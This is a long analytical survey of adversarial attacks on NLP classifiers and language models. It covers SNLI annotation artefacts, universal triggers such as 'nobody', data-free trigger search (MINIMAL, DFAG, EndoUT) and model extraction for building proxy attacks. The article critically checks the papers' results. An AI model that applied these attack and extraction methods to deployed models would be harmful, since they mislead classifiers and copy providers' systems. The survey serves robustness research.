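Counting works on SNLI because of how people wrote the hypotheses. The dataset's creators showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues infer that the workers used shortcuts. For entailment, the workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they negated the caption or described someone as asleep, which rules out nearly any activity. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

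Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts. The instructions given to workers may have encouraged some of them. The sample entailment for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words with the highest PMI for entailment.

A hypothesis-only classifier, which is trained without the premise, measures how well the artefacts predict the label. If the label depends on how the two sentences relate, the classifier should do no better than chance. Gururangan and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier this way and reached 67.0% on SNLI, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network. Even Naive Bayes, using only single words, reached 64% in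 tests by Proebsting and Poliak.

Models that see both sentences also rely on these patterns. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second, and DA scored 92.4% and 69.4%. Both are well above chance on the second group, so they do use the premise. But when a phrase in the hypothesis strongly predicts the label, using the premise does little to reduce training error. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI's training set, and every one of those hypotheses was labeled a contradiction.

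### Why contradictions resist

Contradiction pairs are hard to flip, even though some words strongly signal another label. Verma and Agarwal found that 96% of the hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, and all of those with "joyously" are neutral. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "joyously" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to almost zero, but lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by only 20 points. The trigger and the model were the same in both tests, so the resistance must come from the contradiction pairs themselves.

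Word overlap explains why triggers don't move predictions to entailment. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailment hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, according to Gururangan and colleagues. Models learn this pattern. In a test described in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), models with standard training almost always predict entailment for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

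Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured the effect across the full range of word overlap. They trained BERT, a pretrained transformer, on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts, and tested it on SNLI. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, BERT correctly classified 99.7% of entailment pairs and 13.3% of non-entailment pairs. When the premise contained some of the hypothesis's words but less than a fifth of them, it correctly classified 55.5% of entailment pairs and 96.7% of non-entailment pairs.

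A trigger is usually a word that the premise doesn't contain, so adding it to the hypothesis lowers the overlap between the two. If all seven words of a hypothesis appear in the premise, one such trigger lowers the overlap to seven words in eight. If models treat low overlap as a sign against entailment, nearly every trigger pushes them away from that label, whatever the attacker intended. This fits Verma and Agarwal's report that the share of contradiction pairs ELECTRA labelled entailment fell under attack, from 1.31% to 0.60%. The lower overlap would also help explain why random words reduce accuracy mainly on entailment pairs.

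Overlap doesn't explain why so few contradiction pairs move to neutral, since neutral hypotheses also tend to introduce new words. Verma and Agarwal attribute the resistance to telling words already in contradiction hypotheses, but these words may not be common enough to explain it either. Verma and Agarwal's count for the five most telling words matches the sum of the top five frequencies in a table by Poliak and colleagues. Judging by how common "sleeping" and "Nobody" are in Proebsting and Poliak's larger sample, that table covers roughly 10,000 pairs, about a third of them contradictions. If so, the five words appear in at most a tenth of contradiction hypotheses, while about 84% of contradiction pairs survived the attack on ELECTRA. The explanation works only if many less telling words account for most of the resistance.

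The logic of the task may also protect contradictions. Adding an unsupported detail to an entailed sentence makes it neutral, but a sentence that contradicts the premise still contradicts it after the addition. A model that has learned this would correctly keep its answer when "joyously" is added before a contradiction. No published experiment seems to separate this effect from that of words that give away the label.

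### When the target's data is private

SNLI is public, but an attacker whose target was trained on private data has to count words in something similar, and the attack depends on whether the two datasets share the same patterns. (With the model but no data, the attacker can instead recover telling words from the model itself, as Singla and colleagues did.)

Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, using the instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received. They then trained separate hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on SNLI and on each model's hypotheses, and tested each classifier on the other sets. The classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI itself, 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 70% on Llama 2's and 65% on Mistral 7B's. The classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 65% on SNLI, and the one trained on Mistral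 7B's scored 51%.

An attacker could therefore have a language model write the data and count the words in it. Some words that signal a label would carry over to other datasets. In GPT-4's sentences, 92% of the 16,281 occurrences of "swimming" are in contradictions, and Román Jaimes found that 83% of SNLI hypotheses with "swimming in" are contradictions. Other words would not carry over, such as "The", which signals contradiction in Mistral's sentences, perhaps because the model copied it from the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether words counted in one dataset work as triggers against a model trained on another.

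How people made a dataset seems to matter more than its subject. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on four of them a hypothesis-only classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. One of the four, MPE, uses captions from the same photo collection as SNLI. But its creators produced the hypotheses by simplifying existing captions and had people label them afterwards, so nobody wrote a sentence to fit a label. Even the words in MPE that best predict a label do so only weakly. Who writes the sentences also matters. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has parts written by lay people and by experts. The top three words for contradiction in the lay part were all negations, while the expert part had one negation and lower PMI values overall. An outsider attacking a private classifier would therefore want to know how the company collected its examples, but the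 company may never have published this.

### Cleaned data and newer models

Deleting the examples that give their labels away can create new clues to the labels. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment hypotheses, making it a sign of those labels instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels.

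Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite premises so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. After further training on these examples, ELECTRA labeled both versions of a pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The new examples target only 20 of the two-word phrases most strongly associated with a label, so an attacker could use phrases further down the list. The experiment did not test triggers.

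Another approach leaves the data alone but, in training, gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that this lowered a model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.0%. That is weak evidence of progress, because even a perfectly accurate model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. Rajaee and colleagues tested three debiasing methods and found that they helped with non-entailment pairs at full overlap but did almost nothing about the bias against entailment at low overlap.

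Newer datasets may have fewer artefacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested two versions of Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on the hypotheses alone. Their F1 scores were between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that simple artefacts are not a problem. If the models had not been trained on the dataset, as seems likely, the test can't support that conclusion, because the models had no chance to learn the dataset's word patterns. A model that sensibly answered "neutral" whenever it had no premise would also score below chance.

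By the same reasoning, counting may work less well against a large model that performs the task from instructions. The attack exploits what a classifier learned from one dataset's labels, and such a model may have learned little from them. No one seems to have published a test of counted triggers on this kind of model.

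## Triggers from the model alone, with no data

Someone who downloads a trained classifier often gets its weights but not its training examples. Singla and colleagues designed MINIMAL for this situation, to find universal triggers without any task data. The method first uses the model to make artificial inputs, then runs the usual gradient search on them as if they were real data. On SNLI, it finds "nobody", the same trigger that the search with labelled pairs finds.

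The method works without data but requires the model's weights, so it is of little direct use to an attacker with only API access.

### Step one: class impressions

The artificial inputs, called class impressions, are optimised so that the model confidently assigns each one to a single class. The term comes from work on images. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018), researchers made ten impressions for each of 1,000 categories, each from a different starting image, and used all 10,000 to build a universal image perturbation.

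For text, the attacker picks a class *c* and looks for the input *x* that minimises

−log *p*(*c* | *x*)

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that class. The search starts from a meaningless row of words, "the the ... the". It then swaps words until the model is confident, using the replacement rule from the trigger search on the whole input instead of on a word in front of it.

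In an invented example, a film review classifier gives the four-word impression "the the the the" a 50% probability of being negative, a loss of 0.69. Replacing the first word with "dull" raises the probability to 85% and lowers the loss to 0.16. Three more replacements produce "dull lifeless tedious script", with a probability of 99.9% and a loss of 0.001. Nobody would write this as a review, but it contains words that the model treats as strong signs of a negative one.

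An attacker needs many different impressions, but a search that starts from the same sequence of words and makes the same choices will always produce the same one. *Finding the Cheat Code*, a later blog post by one of the paper's authors, describes the search as starting from random tokens, which would provide the variety.

### Step two: the trigger

To make the model classify positive reviews as negative, the attacker generates impressions of the positive class, puts a candidate trigger in front of each one, and searches for the trigger that minimises the average loss for the negative label. Wallace and colleagues ran the same search on real examples. The impressions don't need labelling, because the attacker chose each one's class before generating it.

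Nearly every word in an impression points to its class, while an ordinary review has many neutral words, so a trigger that flips the impression should flip the review more easily. But impressions have no grammar, and a model that depends on word order may respond differently to a real sentence. The attacker can't tell from the impressions alone which effect is stronger.

### Results on three tasks

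Singla and colleagues tested MINIMAL on SNLI, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC). SST consists of sentences from film reviews, and on MRPC, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

On SNLI, the data-free trigger "nobody" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 91% to 0.06%. On SST, the data-free trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Triggers found with data lowered accuracy to the same levels. On SNLI, the search with data also found "nobody", so the data-free trigger transfers from ESIM to DA just as well. An attacker with one SNLI model and no sentence pairs can therefore break another SNLI model without having seen it.

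The results on MRPC are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Singla and colleagues write that accuracy dropped by more than 70% on both classes, but in their table it falls from 95% to 45% on one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other. These drops are 50 and 19.3 percentage points, or 53% and 24% of the starting accuracy, so the claim is wrong whether the 70% means percentage points or a relative loss.

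Triggers may be less effective on MRPC because of how the dataset was built. Its sentences come from news articles and annotators labeled the pairs afterwards, whereas SNLI's crowd workers wrote sentences to fit a given label. MRPC may therefore contain fewer words that hint at the label, so a model trained on it would learn fewer for an attacker to recover. Singla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

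*Finding the Cheat Code* argues that a developer who tests a model only with data-based attacks will get "an overly optimistic picture" of its robustness. The main results give little support for this. The data-free triggers were only as strong as the data-based ones, and a developer who ran the older search on SNLI would have found the same word. Developers also have their own data, so they don't need a substitute for it. The experiment does show that keeping the data secret won't protect a model whose weights are public.

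### What the sample counts measure

Singla and colleagues compare the number of real samples that the data-based search requires with the number of artificial ones that MINIMAL generates.

| Task | Real samples, data-based search | Generated samples, MINIMAL |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 900 | 300 |
| SNLI | 9,000 | 400 |
| MRPC | 800 | 300 |

The figure of 9,000 for SNLI, where the reduction looks largest, reflects only the size of the development set. If a few hundred real pairs were enough, the two methods would need similar numbers of inputs, and an attacker writing one sentence pair a minute could finish 400 in under seven hours.

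The table also calls the generated samples "queries", which understates how many times the attack runs the model. The 400 queries for SNLI are 400 finished impressions, and the search needs many runs to make each one.

As a rough estimate, suppose an impression has ten words and the search replaces each word once. For each replacement, it computes one gradient and then tries 40 candidate words, the number that Wallace and colleagues used on SNLI. That takes 41 model evaluations per word, 410 per impression and 164,000 for 400 impressions, all before the trigger search starts. Longer impressions or a second pass over the words would take more. For a small classifier, 164,000 evaluations take little compute on the attacker's own computer, but a provider would have a good chance of noticing that many queries to its API.

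### Checking a trigger still takes real examples

*Finding the Cheat Code* points out that earlier methods needed examples both to build a trigger and to test it. MINIMAL removes the need for examples only in building the trigger, although the paper says it removes the need entirely. Singla and colleagues measured the fall from 93.6% to 9.6% on SST using real, labelled reviews. Without those reviews, they would have known how the trigger affected their impressions but not how it affected text a person might write.

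On SST and SNLI, an attacker who skipped the check would have been lucky, because the triggers worked anyway. On MRPC, the trigger was much less effective than "nobody" is on SNLI. The model still classified 61.6% of one class correctly, so an attacker who skipped the check could have badly overestimated the trigger.

A few hand-written examples are enough for the check. But an attacker who can write those can also write a few hundred, so building a trigger without data helps most when examples are hard to write. An example is a classifier that sorts documents into a company's internal categories, which the attacker doesn't understand. The impressions might then show which words the model associates with each category, though no one seems to have tried this.

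### Why the weights are enough

Singla and colleagues looked at the words in their impressions and found that they have low entropy and high PMI, the measure of how strongly a word and a label go together. Entropy measures how uncertain the label remains once the word is known. If a word appears in contradictions 90% of the time and in entailment and neutral hypotheses 5% of the time each, its entropy is

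−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.57 bits

A word that appears equally often with each of the three labels has an entropy of log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, and a word that appears with only one label has an entropy of zero.

An attacker with the SNLI dataset but no model can find words associated with a label by counting. MINIMAL finds them using the model's weights, because a classifier trained on SNLI has learned the same associations. A gradient-guided search for an input that the model confidently classifies as contradiction leads to words like "nobody". The attacker can therefore learn much of what the hypotheses would show about these associations without seeing them.

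An attacker with the model can also use its gradient to measure a word's effect on the classifier directly, which word counts can't do. A word may be common with one label and still have little effect, because other words in the same sentences already predict the label.

### Why this is not an attack through an API

Singla and colleagues motivate their method, which needs no training data, with the example of a commercial Google API that rates the sentiment of a text. An attacker would be unlikely to have Google's training data. However, Google Cloud's documentation, *Analyzing Sentiment*, shows that a user sends a text and receives two numbers, a score and a magnitude, for the document and for each sentence in it. For "Enjoy your vacation!" both are 0.8. A score above zero means positive sentiment, and a score below zero means negative sentiment.

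MINIMAL can't work from those two numbers alone, because both of its steps need the gradient of the loss with respect to the word embeddings, and the API returns neither gradients nor embeddings. The attacker also can't estimate the gradient by making tiny changes to an embedding, because the API accepts only text.

An attacker could try to build impressions from the scores by testing one word after another. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, choosing the best word for one position would take 40,000 queries instead of 41 evaluations. A ten-word impression would take 400,000 queries, and 400 impressions would take 160 million. A more efficient search would need far fewer, but it would be a different attack, and MINIMAL's results would be weak evidence of how well it worked.

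*Finding the Cheat Code* correctly says that its method starts from "only model parameters". It then describes those parameters as "often distributed, downloaded, served via API, or extracted through repeated queries". A model served through an API belongs in a separate category, because the provider keeps the weights. Extraction can give the attacker a copy to work on, but it takes queries, and often inputs to send as queries, which aren't included in the data-free attack's stated requirements.

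The threat is realistic for openly shared models. Developers routinely upload fine-tuned classifiers to public model hubs, sometimes without the data, and anyone can compute gradients on them. If a company uses such a classifier behind its own API, an attacker who recognises it can build the trigger on the public copy and send the company only the finished input. The method also works on a classifier that runs on a customer's device, if the customer can extract the weights.

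### One sentence in place of 400 impressions

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, parallel work by Li, Liu and colleagues, presents Data-Free Adjusted Gradient (DFAG), a method that searches for a trigger using one example instead of a set of inputs. The example can be any text that doesn't belong to the class the attacker is aiming for, so the attacker can write it by hand.

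The gradient from one example is unreliable, because a small change to the input can alter the gradient a lot. DFAG therefore makes ten variants of the example and averages their gradients to choose the next trigger words. The variants are lists of numbers that correspond to no actual text. Li and colleagues tried two ways of making them. One adds a little random noise to the embeddings. The other takes ten evenly spaced points on a straight line from zero to the original embeddings, so the first variant is a tenth of the original and the last is the original. The search stops after at most ten rounds.

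They compared both versions with the data-based attack on film reviews (SST-2, a two-class version of SST), Yelp reviews and news topics (AG-News). The target class was negative for the reviews and business for the news. The table gives the share of examples from other classes that the trigger moved into the target class, for some of the 36 combinations of dataset, network and embeddings. An LSTM is a network that processes a text word by word, and a CNN detects patterns in short runs of words.

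| Dataset and network | Data-based | DFAG, noise | DFAG, line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LSTM | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| SST-2, CNN | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 55% | 26% | 100% |
| Yelp, CNN | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AG-News, CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-2, self-attention with BERT embeddings | 16% | 15% | 0% |

The data-based attack had some success in 33 of the 36 combinations. In 23 of those, the better version of DFAG did at least 90% as well. Li and colleagues use the better version in their summary, but an attacker would have to test both on real examples to know which one that is. An attacker who always used the noise version would have reached that level in 19 cases, and one who always used the line version in 15. The complete failure on the Yelp CNN is another reason to check a trigger before relying on it.

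The experiments did use some data. Li and colleagues took the single example from the test set instead of writing it, and they built the list of candidate words from the training data for all models except those with BERT. Neither choice is likely to have helped the attack much, because the example only has to be outside the target class, and an attacker who has a model's weights will normally have its vocabulary too.

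A single sentence could often replace a whole dataset in the search, which suggests that the trigger depends mostly on the model. On SST-2, 16 of the 21 trigger words that DFAG found also came up in the data-based search. On Yelp the overlap was only one word in eight, which Li and colleagues attribute to its vocabulary of almost 750,000 words. With that many candidates, several different triggers may work equally well.

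Li and colleagues say that class impressions make the search converge faster but aren't necessary. However, their published results compare DFAG with the data-based attack, not with MINIMAL, so they don't show how much impressions help MINIMAL or whether impressions prevent failures like the one on Yelp.

With some DFAG triggers, the model's new label may not be wrong. Li and colleagues filtered out sentiment words, but the triggers for pushing Yelp predictions towards negative still included "Horrible" and "inedible", and a restaurant review that begins with "inedible" may well be negative.

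They also report that triggers for LSTMs and CNNs consist of words closely tied to the target class, while triggers for self-attention networks (the design used in transformers) do not. The Yelp figures agree with this. Of the 4,158 occurrences of "horrible", 4,136 are in negative reviews, compared with only 8 of the 41 occurrences of "restrain", a trigger for self-attention. The SST-2 figures are hard to believe, because they show "refreshingly" only in negative reviews and "mess" in negative reviews once out of 30 occurrences. If someone swapped the two classes when counting, the pattern on that dataset would be the reverse of the one they describe.

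Having data made little difference against models that used BERT's embeddings. The data-based attack succeeded at most 43% of the time on these models, and no more than 4% on news topics. DFAG usually did somewhat worse.

### Data-free triggers and newer models

MINIMAL and DFAG both attack classifiers, and no one seems to have published a test of either on chat models from 2025 or 2026. Research on triggers for classifiers still tends to assume the attacker has a dataset. Arockiaraj and colleagues, for example, used SST to find triggers that read more like natural phrases. These triggers reduced accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones.

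A chat model presents a new difficulty, because it has no fixed set of classes for which to make impressions. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, avoid this by using the model's own normal behaviour as the reference. Their method, EndoUT, takes an ordinary instruction and records the token with which the model would most probably begin its answer. It then adds a short piece of text and measures how much less probable that token becomes:

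log *p*(token | instruction) − log *p*(token | instruction + added text)

If the added text reduces the probability that the model begins its answer with "Paris" from 90% to 0.9%, the result is log(100), or about 4.6. A second, smaller language model proposes the added texts, and reinforcement learning trains it to write ones that score higher. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring text and appends it unchanged to every later input.

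Wu and colleagues tried this on four open-weight models from 2024, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The triggers lowered the average score across nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following by 40.2 points. The loss was 66.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Triggers in the style of Wallace and colleagues had almost no effect on the same models, with an average change of +0.4 points. MINIMAL's success on classifiers therefore doesn't show that it would work on these models.

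EndoUT used 14,824 instructions from a public dataset, but it needs no labels, target answers or benchmark scores. In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues had the smaller model generate a trigger for a fixed placeholder and placed it in front of the input. The average loss was 16.3 points, compared with 25.1 for a trigger selected on real instructions and placed in the same position. Even the control probably depended on data, because the smaller model had likely been trained on the instructions first.

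The methods therefore make different demands:

| Method | Data used to build the trigger | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Labelled development set | Weights and gradients |
| MINIMAL | None | Weights and gradients |
| DFAG | One example outside the target class | Weights and gradients |
| EndoUT | 14,824 unlabelled instructions | Next-token probabilities |

Without benchmark scores, an attacker using EndoUT also can't tell how much damage to expect. When Wu and colleagues replaced the model that proposes texts with a larger one from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.4 points instead of 66.5. With another proposer, Gemma-2-9B lost only 1.1 points. The attacker doesn't choose how the target fails, either. In a sample of the errors, Qwen mostly stopped after a very short answer, while Mistral mostly wrote at length about something else.

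EndoUT reads the target's probabilities and never computes a gradient through it, so it looks closer to an attack that could work through an API. However, it would require many queries. The final ranking alone takes two passes for each instruction, or 29,648 in total, and training the smaller model takes many more. The method also needs the probability of a token that the trigger has made extremely unlikely. The best trigger for Qwen scored 62.1, which means the token became about 10²⁷ times less probable if the logarithms are natural. An API that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens would leave this one out. The attacker would see that the token had dropped off the list but not how far its probability had fallen, and so could not rank the strongest triggers. Wu and colleagues leave models with restricted access as an open problem.

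## Proxy models trained by the attacker

An outsider who cannot access a closed classifier's weights can build the attack on a proxy model instead. To train the proxy, the attacker needs labelled examples. The attacker can get them from a public dataset for the same task, without contacting the target, or by sending unlabelled texts to the target and recording its answers. Training a proxy on the target's answers is called model extraction. Published extraction attacks have used between 50 and about 4.5 million queries, so it matters whether the target's answers produce a better proxy than public data would.

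### Proxies trained on public data

Song, Yu and colleagues tested public-data proxies in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They trained an LSTM on the film reviews in SST and used the 872 reviews in its development set to find triggers. They then tried the triggers on a BERT classifier not used in the search. BERT's accuracy, initially 92.9% on positive reviews and 91.2% on negative ones, fell by 13.9% and 51.2% respectively. If these drops are in percentage points, BERT still classified about 79% of positive reviews correctly but only 40% of negative ones. With BERT as the proxy and the LSTM as the target, accuracy fell more on positive reviews (41.3%) than on negative ones (25.3%).

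BERT and the LSTM were trained on the same data, which an outsider could rarely arrange. Another test used two LSTMs, one trained on SST and the other on IMDB, a different collection of film reviews. Triggers designed for the SST model cut the IMDB model's accuracy by 28.9% on positive reviews and 18.1% on negative ones. Triggers designed for the IMDB model cut the SST model's accuracy by 33.7% and 30.1%. By comparison, eight-word triggers cut the accuracy of the SST model they were designed for by 62 and 74 points.

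An outsider's proxy will usually differ from the target in both architecture and training data. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, lists this as a separate level of transfer and reports that attacks on text lose much of their strength when they transfer. Song and colleagues changed either the architecture or the training data, but not both at once. They also did not measure how much an arbitrary phrase would lower the target's accuracy, so part of each drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with the proxy.

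In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) used a proxy that differed from the target in both model and training data, and sent no queries to the target while building the attack. For each of four tasks, they trained the target on one dataset and the proxy on another. The target was BERT, and the proxy was GPT-2 with one added layer of about 1,000 trainable parameters that turns GPT-2's internal state into a label.

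The attack keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new word, the gradient of the proxy's loss shifts GPT-2's internal state in ten small steps towards the wrong label. The attack then draws the word with a probability proportional to

*p*(word)^0.03 × *p̃*(word)^0.97

where *p* is GPT-2's ordinary probability for the word and *p̃* is its probability after the shift. The ordinary probability is there to keep the text fluent. Each text gets one rewritten version and one attempt.

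The rewritten text changed BERT's label 54.6% and 43.3% of the time on EDENCE and FAS, two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% of the time on the spam datasets Assassin and Enron. Text length may explain much of the difference. The sensitive texts average 22 and 29 words, while the spam messages average about 310, so roughly 155 of a spam message's original words remain after the attack. The method worked better against a CNN trained from scratch, with success rates of 64.6% on FAS and 23.5% on Assassin.

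Na and colleagues say the method needs 0.2 million task examples. Their eight training sets add up to 185,295 examples, so the 0.2 million is probably the total for all eight attacks. The proxy for the attack on EDENCE used only the 33,814 examples in FAS, and the one for the attack on Enron used the 2,081 in Assassin.

### Whether the label survives a rewrite

If an attack replaces half of a text, the original label may no longer apply. For example, one sentence in EDENCE places two named people in the office of Enron's chairman, but the rewritten version only places them in the same Enron group. If the office made the original sentence sensitive, a detector is right to let the rewritten version through.

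Na and colleagues had four people judge 50 pairs of original and rewritten texts from each of two datasets. On FAS, the judges labeled 84% of the originals and 82% of the rewritten texts correctly. If half of the successful attacks on FAS had really changed the text's class, about 22% of all texts would have changed class, and the judges' accuracy should have fallen by about 15 points instead of two. Most of the successes were therefore probably real errors by the classifier. On the other dataset, the judges labeled 97% of the originals and 94% of the rewritten texts correctly, but the paper calls this dataset HSOL (toxic posts) in the text and Assassin in the table. The judges did not see texts from EDENCE, the dataset where the attack worked best.

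It is less clear how much the proxy contributes. On Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, success rose only slightly as the researchers gave the shifted probabilities more weight. Much of the effect may come from replacing half of the text with any fluent text, which requires no proxy. The replacement also removes half of any message the attacker wants readers to see.

### Copying the target from its answers

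Researchers have copied models through their APIs since at least 2016, starting with simple ones such as decision trees, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied BERT models without any of the targets' training data.

The attacker first needs texts to send. Krishna and colleagues tried sentences from Wikipedia and strings of random words. For MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, they used one of these texts as the premise and replaced three of its words at random to make the hypothesis, which rarely produced a meaningful pair.

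The attacker then sends the texts to the target and stores the answers. Suppose the target gives one pair a 70% probability of entailment and another 99%. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the first pair is close to the boundary between two labels, while one who sees only labels gets "entailment" for both pairs.

Next, the attacker downloads a public pretrained model such as BERT and trains it further on the stored texts and answers. The attacker can read the weights of the resulting copy, so any gradient-based search will run on it. Finally, the attacker sends the target the attacks that fool the copy. This outline has changed little. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six extraction attacks on language models that return only text. All six send queries and train on the responses, but they differ in how they choose the queries and train the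 copy.

Krishna and colleagues stopped after copying their target, but *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) also describes using the copy to attack the target. The researchers trained copies of BERT classifiers by querying them with Amazon reviews or news articles instead of the targets' own training data. They then used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text and added typos to those words. The transfer rate is the share of these misspelt texts that the target misclassified. The prices are the researchers' estimates from Google's rates at the time.

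| Task | Queries | Price | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna: film reviews (SST-2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | not measured |
| Krishna: sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | not measured |
| He: blog topics | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% |
| He: Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% |
| He: news topics (AG News) | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
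| He: Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% |

Sentence pairs were much harder to copy than reviews. When the number of queries was cut to a tenth, the copy for film reviews still reached 89.6% with about 6,700 queries, while the copy for sentence pairs dropped to 68.0% with about 39,000. The queries cost a trivial amount in every case. Their volume is a bigger problem for the attacker, because a provider can look for it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a way to do this by comparing batches of queries with normal traffic.

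The MultiNLI copy is the closest published case to extracting an SNLI classifier, and no one seems to have searched it for triggers. Such a search might work poorly, because the strong SNLI triggers rely on the target connecting words such as "nobody" with a label, and a copy can learn that connection only from queries that contain the word. If the queries use random replacement words, "nobody" would appear only by chance. An attacker who knew how people wrote SNLI's hypotheses could choose better queries, but might also be able to guess the trigger without a copy.

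The transfer rates found by He and colleagues depend heavily on the attack as well as the copy. On Trustpilot reviews, the gradient-guided typing errors had a transfer rate of 48.6%, while the three other attacks on the same copy reached between 18.4% and 27.5%. Transfer rates from papers that used different attacks are therefore a poor way to compare proxies.

### Copies of translation systems

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the commercial translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, which returned German text without scores. They then trained a copy of each system on the translations. Every copy came within 0.6 points of its original on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

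The translations would have cost $12,803 at Google's official rates. The researchers estimate that collecting them through a service's free demo page would cost about $10 in computing time, because many such pages had no rate limit.

One attack changed words in an English sentence to make the system replace a German word with its opposite. It worked on the copies for 77.0% to 87.5% of 200 sentences. Of those successes, 22% transferred to Google, 12% to Bing and 23% to Systran. The attacker could therefore cause the chosen error on Google in about 19% of the sentences. Another attack turned the input into nonsense without changing the translation, and it transferred 11.0% to 17.5% of the time.

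Universal attacks worked better. Wallace, Stern and Song found a seven-token phrase that, when added to the end of any sentence, made Systran's translation almost unrelated to its original one. The BLEU score between the two translations was 5.46, compared with about 60 after seven random tokens. Another phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences. Universal attacks may transfer better than attacks on a single sentence because a phrase that works on a whole batch has to exploit something more general than a quirk of the copy, and the original is more likely to share that weakness. But the researchers tested each phrase on only one service, so the evidence for this explanation is slight. All these results date from April 2020, and the researchers reported the weaknesses to the three companies.

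### What makes a good proxy

A copy can be nearly as accurate as the target and still be poorly suited to building attacks against it. He et al. show this with copies of AG News classifiers that differ in architecture. BERT-large is a bigger version of BERT-base, and RoBERTa is a related model with different pretraining.

| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
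| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

Against BERT-base, the larger copy was slightly more accurate, but its attacks transferred 10 points less often. Krishna and colleagues found that an attacker who wants an accurate copy should use the strongest pretrained model available, whatever the target. For transferring attacks, matching the target's architecture seems to work better, though an outsider may not know that architecture. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* likewise reports that attacks consistently transfer better within an architecture than between architectures.

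Hiding the target's scores has a similar effect. When the target returned only labels, the copies made by He and colleagues lost between 0.4 and 2.6 points of accuracy, but their attacks' transfer rate fell by between 8 and 15 points. Krishna and colleagues also found copies trained on labels alone almost as accurate as those trained on scores, and concluded that hiding the scores is not a viable defence. That conclusion holds for copies meant as a cheap replacement for the service, but is weaker for copies used to attack it.

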